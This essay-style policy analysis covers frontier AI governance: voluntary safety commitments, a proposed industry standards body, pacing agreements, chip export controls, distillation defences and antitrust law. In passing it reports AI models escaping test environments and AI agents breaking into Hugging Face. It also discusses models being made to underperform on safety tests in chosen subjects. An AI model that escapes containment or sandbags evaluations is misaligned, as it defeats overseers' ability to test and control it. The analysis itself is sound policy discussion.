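A company can join some other groups just by signing a document. In May 2024 leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of signatories at 20. They promised to assess and reduce the dangers of their models, protect the models against theft, and publish a safety framework that explains how.

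CSIS compared the Seoul commitments with eight other sets of rules, most of them state bills. It found that the commitments and a framework Anthropic had proposed were the least demanding. Each signatory has much freedom to decide what the commitments mean for its own business. A company that doesn't sign suffers some damage to its reputation at most.

The Seoul promises may still have mattered more than they seem to. Their elements (a published framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk) also appear in the laws of California and New York, and CSIS observed that the state proposals closest to industry practice were the ones that became law. Large developers that never signed anything now have similar duties in those states. Supporters of self-government can fairly claim that companies worked out in advance what a legislature could reasonably demand, though critics can reply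 that the companies also limited what it could demand.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came about differently, because the government called the meeting. According to NDTV Profit, the six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will make sure that the controls work. An outside auditor will check both, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the internal team and read the auditor's reports.

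The companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it keeps the arrangement flexible. The institute, which generally favours light regulation, also points out that the promises are public. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might therefore be able to punish a company that breaks them. If so, signing adds a legal risk that a company could avoid by staying out, and it would lose very little by doing so.

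President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the next attempt. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks that would build on earlier efforts such as the Seoul commitments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the developers also promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models, and set up ways to shut the models down. Evaluation results, except for sensitive details, would go into a public repository.

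Ten companies and six countries signed Macron's Paris Call on 9 November. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury Secretary, but their governments did not sign, and neither did China. The declaration set no shared limit on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French safety organisation, complained that it had no means of enforcement.

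Anyone can still endorse the Paris Call, and BetaKit noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. A company that stays out gives up some publicity and perhaps some influence over the common tests. Several signatories aren't competing to build the most capable general-purpose models. Black Forest Labs, for instance, makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Their signatures do little to bring more frontier developers under common rules.

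### A standards body that doesn't exist yet

Hassabis's standards body would have a much sharper boundary. Its staff would choose a set of benchmarks and a qualifying score. Any model that reached the score would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a Frontier Lab, regardless of the model's country of origin or whether its weights were public. Models that scored lower, including any from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, so the largest companies would not decide their rivals' status on their own.

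He proposed starting with voluntary rules. Frontier Labs would hand over their models for review up to 30 days before release and work with the body on serious weaknesses found later. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

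At first, a non-member would miss out on what Hassabis called the "significant prestige" of being a Frontier Lab. Later, a developer whose model met the definition could no longer sell it in America without passing the tests.

While the scheme is voluntary and brings prestige, a company near the membership line has a reason to score as high as it can. Hassabis expected some to train for the tests, and he wanted the body to write secret ones. Once membership is required to sell, a company might prefer to score just below the line and skip the review. Secret tests wouldn't fully prevent that, because a developer could make its model perform badly at whole subjects, such as biology. Heim and Koessler raised the same problem with benchmark scores when they argued for using training compute instead. A company that wants customers can't make its model look weak everywhere, but it might in a few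 areas that customers rarely use.

Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured something stronger, a federal agency similar to the one that regulates American aviation, which could block a model's release from its first day.

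Later reports suggest that the body is closer to being set up. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who knew of the plan as saying that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

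At the end of September 2026, the Standards Authority was a plan with a provisional name and no chief executive. Prothom Alo reported that the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about the job. The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or only write the standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

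According to Stan, the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the government dropped out of the plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The remaining plan lacked the part of Hassabis's proposal that would eventually have made the tests compulsory. It also isn't clear whether the new body would be open to new members, as he had proposed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he didn't object to having rules, and that the dispute was about who wrote them and who got to take part. Two months later Cohere signed the Paris Call, which gave no group of companies control over who could join.

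### An agreement to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked his competitors to improve their models more slowly, which was more than any of these groups had asked. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises the three parts of his plan: outside evaluators with permanent access to each laboratory, common safety standards among the frontier laboratories, and cooperation between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might otherwise forbid an agreed pause.

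The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and said that laboratories already had good reasons to move at a safe pace. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competitors test each other's models before release. Cheating would be harder under this arrangement because the testers would have the same expertise as the developer. His proposal is the closest that anyone in the industry has come to the mutual monitoring that Ostrom found in lasting groups.

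Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the obstacle in July. The laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do. If they slow down, it can overtake them, and if they don't, it avoids falling behind. All of them may therefore keep going even if every one would prefer a slower race, since none can safely slow down for long unless the others do too. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that society might need a slower pace.

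This makes incomplete membership much more damaging than it is for a group that only shares information. Suppose that four leading laboratories are nine months ahead of a fifth, which refuses to join. If the four stop for six months and the fifth continues at the same pace, their lead shrinks to three months. If they stop for a year, the fifth is three months ahead, and a company outside the agreement has the most capable model in the world. Knowing this beforehand, the four would probably agree only to a short pause, or insist on a right to restart whenever an outsider came close.

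Admitting evaluators is easier to agree on, because a laboratory can do it without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

### Who belongs to which group

The table covers the four groups with short lists of members or founders, and leaves out the 20 companies that signed in Seoul. It uses the Forum's membership as of June 2025. It includes Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, as an example of the strong developers that belong to none of these groups.

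| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the Standards Authority | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | no | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | no | no | no |
| xAI | no | no | yes | no |
| Nvidia | no | no | yes | no |
| Mistral | no | no | no | yes |
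| Cohere | no | no | no | yes |
| Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI, Synthesia | no | no | no | yes |
| Moonshot AI | no | no | no | no |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column. Fifteen companies have joined or planned at least one of the four groups, and ten of them appear only once. Which companies count as frontier developers therefore depends on which group is used to define them.

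Some of the differences have little to do with capability. Google helped to plan the Standards Authority and signed in Washington, but it stayed out of the Paris Call. Microsoft joined the Paris Call and is in the Forum, but it didn't help to plan the Authority or sign in Washington. Nvidia is best known for the chips that other developers train on. The looser entry rule in the last column brought in more companies, but not Google or Meta. No Chinese developer appears in any column.

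### The developers that safety criteria leave out

The Forum's rules favour companies that are already careful. A developer can't join if it dismisses talk of catastrophe, because it would have to acknowledge the risks publicly, or if it never delays a release for safety reasons. But these are the developers that most need someone to constrain them.

Törbel's rules bound every citizen with grazing rights, whether or not they were honest. The Forum offers membership only after checking a company's conduct, so it can certify good practice but has no effect on a company that lacks it and doesn't apply.

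The events of 2026 complicate this objection, because the companies inside the Forum turned out to need binding rules too. In September Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate. All four had met the Forum's criteria. Rules for these companies alone would still have covered some of the most serious known incidents. The incidents don't show that outsiders are safer, because a company that looks hard for failures and reports them will seem worse than one that does neither.

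Membership is also a poor guide to whether a company would accept a burdensome rule. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the White House accord, but its chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown. The head of xAI, which wasn't in the Forum in June 2025, supported one. Both leaders might change their positions if faced with an actual agreement that set dates.

Hassabis's definition avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on a laboratory's virtue. A reckless laboratory would count as a Frontier Lab if its model scored high enough. But in the voluntary stage, the laboratory could accept the title but refuse the review, or ignore the body.

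### Why brokers belong to FINRA

Supporters of self-government reply that others can give developers a reason to join. Hospitals and banks could buy only from developers that had passed a recognised body's tests. Insurers could charge those developers less, or refuse to cover the rest. Governments could make membership a condition of public contracts.

A membership scheme would attract some developers more than others. Suppose membership costs $30 million a year in fees, testing and delayed releases. A developer that sells $500 million of services a year to hospitals and banks, at a 20 per cent profit margin, would risk $100 million in annual profit by staying out, so it would join. A second developer earns the same amount from a chat app whose users never ask about certificates, so it would save $30 million a year by staying out. A third gives its model away and has few customers to lose.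 Developers with cautious buyers are the easiest to attract, but they probably had the most reason to be careful anyway.

Governments have some influence over developers even without passing a law. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. All five do business in America and have reason to stay on good terms with its government. A developer that works mainly in another country has much less reason to do so.

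Hassabis and the planners of the Standards Authority took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy reported for the Council on Foreign Relations that, within days of Hassabis's essay, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

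Brokers join FINRA because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A firm that FINRA expels can't simply carry on as an independent broker. FINRA's fines and inspections work because members can't escape them by resigning.

As the three companies planned it in September, the Standards Authority would be funded like FINRA and set standards as FINRA does, but no law would require developers to join. If it withdrew a developer's certificate, the developer could still train and sell models. SEC supervision also gives small brokers some protection against rules that large brokers write for their own benefit. Cohere would have no such protection under a body that its biggest competitors founded and paid for.

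Congress could require frontier developers to join a standards body and bar those that don't from the American market. It would then have to define "frontier developer". The law on brokers can define them by their business, trading securities for other people, which changes slowly. A law on AI developers would have to choose between compute, spending and test scores, and the drafters of the state and federal bills already disagree about which to use.

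## The view that entry can be controlled through chips and model access

If every new developer must first obtain the same scarce inputs, a government doesn't have to recognise new developers in advance. It can watch the few companies that sell those inputs and put conditions on the sale. In Valença, outsiders started fishing in the estuary once they could borrow money for nylon nets, so the lenders had more control over entry than the local fishers did.

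For AI, the inputs are advanced chips and access to the leaders' models. A company needs huge numbers of chips to train a model from scratch. It needs fewer if it distils a stronger model, but then it also needs that model's answers. Whoever controls both inputs could hold back a newcomer without first defining "frontier developer".

### Few makers and very large orders

The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and AI risk, reports that the American and Dutch governments have kept those machines from China since 2019. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls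 has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide.

A newcomer needs a lot of chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, and might manage 40 per cent of that in a long training run. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws, would therefore take about 32,000 of them three months. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts, so they need a site with an industrial power supply. The developer's chip supplier or landlord will know that it has become a very large customer, even if it can hide its methods from competitors.

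Belfield expected this to become a stronger point of control as training runs grew. In 2024 he thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, might be possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power. Only five or ten companies might be able to pay for that, so regulators could concentrate on them.

### Five ways to get 32,000 chips

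By late 2026, American rules obstruct each of the obvious ways for a company headquartered in Shenzhen to get those 32,000 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, by default refuses licences to sell the best chips to Chinese companies. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for some less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) capped a supplier's shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what it shipped to American users. An independent laboratory had to test each shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

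A buyer needs a licence if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that BIS made this clear on 31 May. Before then, the rules could be read as letting a subsidiary in another country buy without a licence.

Renting chips was much easier. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap in export controls to a 2009 BIS opinion, which treated computing power supplied over a network as outside the controls. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished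 model.

If each server held the usual eight chips, they had about 2,400, well over the limit that BIS introduced on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. Those 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to projects far smaller than those American safety laws cover.

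The Shenzhen company might instead pay a foreign firm to train the model, or rent through a reseller. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers both the foreign firm that trains for a Chinese client and the client's own affiliates. A supplier must also find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

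Finally, the company could split its order among many data centres, each below the limit. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation for two Washington think tanks, cited a precedent from banking, where American banks must report transactions above $10,000 and some people therefore break large sums into smaller ones. BIS tries to stop companies from doing the same by adding up the computing power of data centres that are "linked", meaning that they share work or copy data as one system. Training a single model across ten sites would probably link them, but a company that used the sites for ten unrelated jobs might stay under the limit.

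The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of resale to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must report sales to them every month.

The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that under these controls Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States itself, though big American operators are unlikely to risk it.

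A start-up in San Francisco would face none of these obstacles, however reckless it was, and could buy as many chips as it could afford. The controls restrict buyers based on where they are headquartered, so they limit even careful Chinese developers.

### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield wanted access to chips to depend on how a developer behaves. His proposal begins with duties that governments had already started to impose, such as giving notice of large training runs and sharing the results of safety tests. A developer that refused them would be unable to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

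The duties would become stricter over time. Regulators might first ask for a risk assessment before each run, and later require their approval before it could start. Auditors would check the largest data centres for secret training. In one technique Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to random chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

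He would extend the bargain to countries, which could import advanced chips only if they regulated their own developers to an agreed standard.

Unlike the voluntary groups, this scheme would give developers a reason to join, because a company that left would lose its supply of new chips. Suppliers could also afford to turn that company away while chips are scarce. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies, expects that it won't be able to meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next.

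The scheme would take effect slowly, because a developer that already owns 100,000 chips could use them for years. Instead of defining a frontier developer, legislators would have to decide how many chips, and of what speed, a company may hold without permission. Chips are easier to count than training compute, and the November rule shows that a government can write such a limit, though not yet that it can enforce one.

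### What the November rule has done so far

The most detailed account of the rule's effects comes from unnamed people in a Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. They described delays at two Chinese developers, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One person said the new limits on computing power could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expected a gap of 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot had begun to look for chips to rent in Europe.

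These are mostly forecasts, which Reuters published a week after the rule took effect. GLM-5.5 was already late, and the source blamed part of that earlier delay on American safeguards against distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and that BIS will decide each case separately.

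Falling prices are some early evidence that customers have changed their plans. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly price of an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian operators looked for American tenants. But the price had begun to fall before BIS announced the rule, and the figures come from a start-up building an exchange for computing power.

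If China lost all the computing power it rents overseas, it would still have most of its capacity. *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, in The Business Times, reports that the investment firm Natixis, citing the Institute for Progress, put the rented share at 23 per cent in 2026. The loss would affect Chinese developers unevenly, since Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than the others do, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA.

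Congress may go further. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence act. The bills would restrict exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and require a way to track chips after sale.

### Access to the leaders' models

Chip controls and limits on model access affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing rented chips would mainly hurt the pre-training of flagship models. Developers would feel safeguards against distillation sooner, because these affect the later training used to improve a model between flagships.

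Distillation helps mostly with that later stage because it supplies only a small share of the text a large model trains on. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. If each answer ran to 1,000 word fragments, Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion. A large model may train on 10 trillion, so the answers would make up only 1.5 per cent of the total. They are far more useful than that share suggests, because they show a weaker model how a stronger one works through hard problems. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, the same effect as having four times as many chips. The estimate is uncertain because nobody outside the companies can see what their models trained on.

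Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and others. OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Moonshot had already denied in July that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model, which it credited to changes in the model's design. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the broader claim that their progress comes from distillation.

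Both sides could be partly right, since a laboratory can improve its design and also train on a competitor's answers. The accusing companies compete with the accused and hold the records of who used their models, so outsiders have little to check the accusations against.

To defend against distillation, developers look for patterns of use that don't resemble an ordinary customer's, and close or restrict those accounts. They can also check who a customer is before selling access in bulk. Many hide a model's step-by-step reasoning and show only the answer or a summary, which gives a distiller less to learn from. This also stops honest customers from seeing how the model reached its answer.

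A company that loses its accounts with one developer can open new ones with another. In April 2026, leading American developers used the Frontier Model Forum to share information about distillation, which could help one developer recognise a distillation campaign that another had found. This is the closest the developers have come to policing access together, as members of the Ayvalik-Haylazli cooperative do when they patrol their lagoon.

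The boundary seems to have held at some companies but not others. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, and that it had turned to models from Google and Meta, both members of the Forum, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to distil. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the account is correct, sharing warnings didn't bring every member up to the same standard of defence, which matters because a distiller needs only one good source.

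A developer can go further and keep its best model from the public. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April left most competitors unable to query it. A newcomer hoping to copy it would have had to wait, settle for a weaker model, or find an approved customer willing to share its answers.

A developer that restricts access to a model gives up revenue for as long as the restriction lasts, and the protection ends once a competitor sells an equally good model. Restricted release also shuts out start-ups that want to build legitimate products on the model. And because a developer gains commercially by denying its best model to competitors, outsiders can't easily tell how much a restriction is motivated by safety.

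### Home-made chips and smuggled ones

Chip controls may encourage the country they target to make its own chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares them to a 1998 law he voted for, which put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and selling them as free of American restrictions. He adds, without giving a source, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

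Supporters of controls reply that these chips are slow and that China can't make all their parts. Based on figures from Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip is rated about 25 times as fast as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at running models. If all 572,000 chips had been Ascend 950DTs, they would have matched about 23,000 Rubins. AI chips also need very fast memory, and 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use memory made in China. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

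The comparison with Rubin is less reassuring if the aim is to keep newcomers from reaching a fixed level. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits for each number. At 8 bits, the Ascend 950DT is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, the same as the H100 at 16 bits in the earlier example. So 32,000 Ascend chips could also perform 10^26 operations in three months, if they ran reliably for that long. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether they can. Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen for now, while China's industry becomes harder to cut off.

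China would have reason to build its own chips even without American controls. After Washington approved sales of H200 chips in January, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect domestic chipmakers. That weakens the argument that America could keep Chinese developers dependent simply by selling them chips.

Smuggling is the other obvious gap. 80,000 Hours describes one case in which smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. They moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, a useful number but only a sixth of what the Shenzhen company needs. Enforcement can also work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, though some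 of that trade may have moved to other routes.

Legal sales could matter far more than smuggling. *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), an article on the tabloid site RadarOnline, cites congressional records showing that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is far more than that smuggling network could have supplied, though approval doesn't prove delivery, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

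Better methods also weaken the controls, because they let a newcomer do more with the chips it has. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. Belfield conceded that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to train across many scattered sites. Toner and Fist worried that heavy rules on large data centres might encourage developers to scatter their training or use weaker chips, and that regulators would then struggle to find them.

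A model that could help someone make a biological weapon becomes cheaper to train every year, however far ahead the leaders are. The usual reply is that the leaders can adopt better methods too and still have more chips. That is a good argument if the purpose is to keep a lead, but a poor one if the purpose is to stop newcomers from building such a model.

### Who holds the keys

Developers have no say over most of these controls. Governments decide who may buy chips, and suppliers can add conditions. In November Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A group of developers therefore remains a claimant on Schlager and Ostrom's scale, and controls access only to its members' own models.

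The table applies the controls to four would-be entrants.

| Would-be entrant | US chip and rental rules, late 2026 | Belfield's conditions on chips | Limits on access to leaders' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| American start-up that trains from scratch | No obstacle | Must accept oversight to get enough chips | Little effect |
| Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia | Data centre needs a licence above the limit | Access depends on its government's rules as well as its own conduct | Slows it down if it relies on distillation |
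| Small European distiller | No obstacle | Probably too small to need permission | Main obstacle |
| Company that adapts an open-weight model | No obstacle unless it is Chinese and needs many chips | Probably too small to need permission | No effect |

Governments also use their power for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and they change their minds. Washington opened a route for H200 sales in January, then restricted overseas rental in November. The November rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China, as Lau and colleagues describe. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. In Mawelle, too, the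 officials who could limit the nets had concerns unrelated to the fish.

Other governments can respond with export controls of their own. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" after the November rule, and an economist at Capital Economics told The Straits Times that these might include tighter limits on critical mineral exports.

A government could still lend its power to a standards body, as American law does for FINRA. Congress could require membership for large chip purchases, and the developers' rules would then apply to any newcomer that needed the chips. The government would have to be willing to refuse chips to an American company that broke the rules, and none of the current controls do that.

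Neither chips nor model access matters much to a newcomer that starts from published weights. BIS's November rule took the opposite approach to weights from the one it took to chips. It repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and also removed the export classification for model weights.

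## The view that entry should stay open

Opponents of a boundary around frontier AI make two arguments. The first is that established developers shouldn't set the terms on which new companies compete with them, because they could use safety as a reason to keep competitors out. Many people who make this argument would accept strict regulation if a government wrote it. The second, broader argument is that the public is better off when many organisations can build and publish powerful models.

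The pasture rules Ostrom studied mostly affected the people who wanted to use the pasture. But when companies limit who may compete with them, or how fast they improve their own products, they also harm their customers.

### Competitors who help to write the rules

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A moat, in business, is protection from new competitors. The FTC enforces American antitrust law together with the Justice Department. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion.

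Safety rules can make it harder for new companies to compete even if nobody intends it, because some of their costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. A testing department that costs $20 million a year uses less than 0.1 per cent of a $30 billion revenue, but a fifth of a $100 million revenue. An incumbent could gain overall by supporting a rule that costs it money if a potential rival can't afford to comply.

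Incumbents can also base the rules on what they already do. The newsletter AI Central made this complaint about the White House accord, whose text suggests that its measures might later become law. The companies that signed already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress required these, smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch.

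Critics on both the right and the left are suspicious of the leading developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warned that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle". On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had accused the American laboratories of forming a cartel, objected to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

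Some of the leading companies also own stakes in their competitors. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

### Sharing a warning and agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

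Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without asking what effect they had. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. Courts judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The challenger must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it has benefits for competition, and the challenger can reply that they could have got those benefits in a less harmful way.

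An agreement to improve models more slowly looks rather like an agreement to produce less. Holland & Knight contrast it with a joint investment in safety research that then lets each laboratory set its own timetable, which a court would view much more kindly.

An agreement among AI developers to slow down might be illegal even if they have a good safety reason for it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thought the decision arguably prevents officials from weighing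 lost competition against a gain in safety.

Sharing information about threats carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could exchange technical details of cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it, with little risk. Mondaq's briefing suggests treating information about weaknesses in AI models the same way, but describes discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development as riskier. The table applies these distinctions to four kinds of cooperation.

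| What the developers do together | Example | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a threat | One warns the others about a new way round its model's safeguards | Low |
| Test models jointly | Each tests the others' models, then makes its own release decisions | Fairly low |
| Set a common standard | All refuse to release a model that fails an agreed test | Depends on who wrote the test and whom it keeps out |
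| Agree on pace | None starts a larger training run for six months | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |

Developers can avoid most of this risk by asking a legislature to set the pace. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals.

### When a group may turn a company away

A group doesn't break the law merely by excluding someone. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court would not presume the expulsion was illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

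In the 1940s, the Associated Press restricted access to its news. The cooperative had more than 1,200 member newspapers, which could not sell its news to outsiders. A member could also make joining much harder and more expensive for an applicant that competed with it. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that these rules violated the Sherman Act. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with one of them.

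The Frontier Model Forum currently looks more like the office-supply cooperative. A company that the Forum turned away could still train and sell models, so it would struggle to show that it needed membership to compete.

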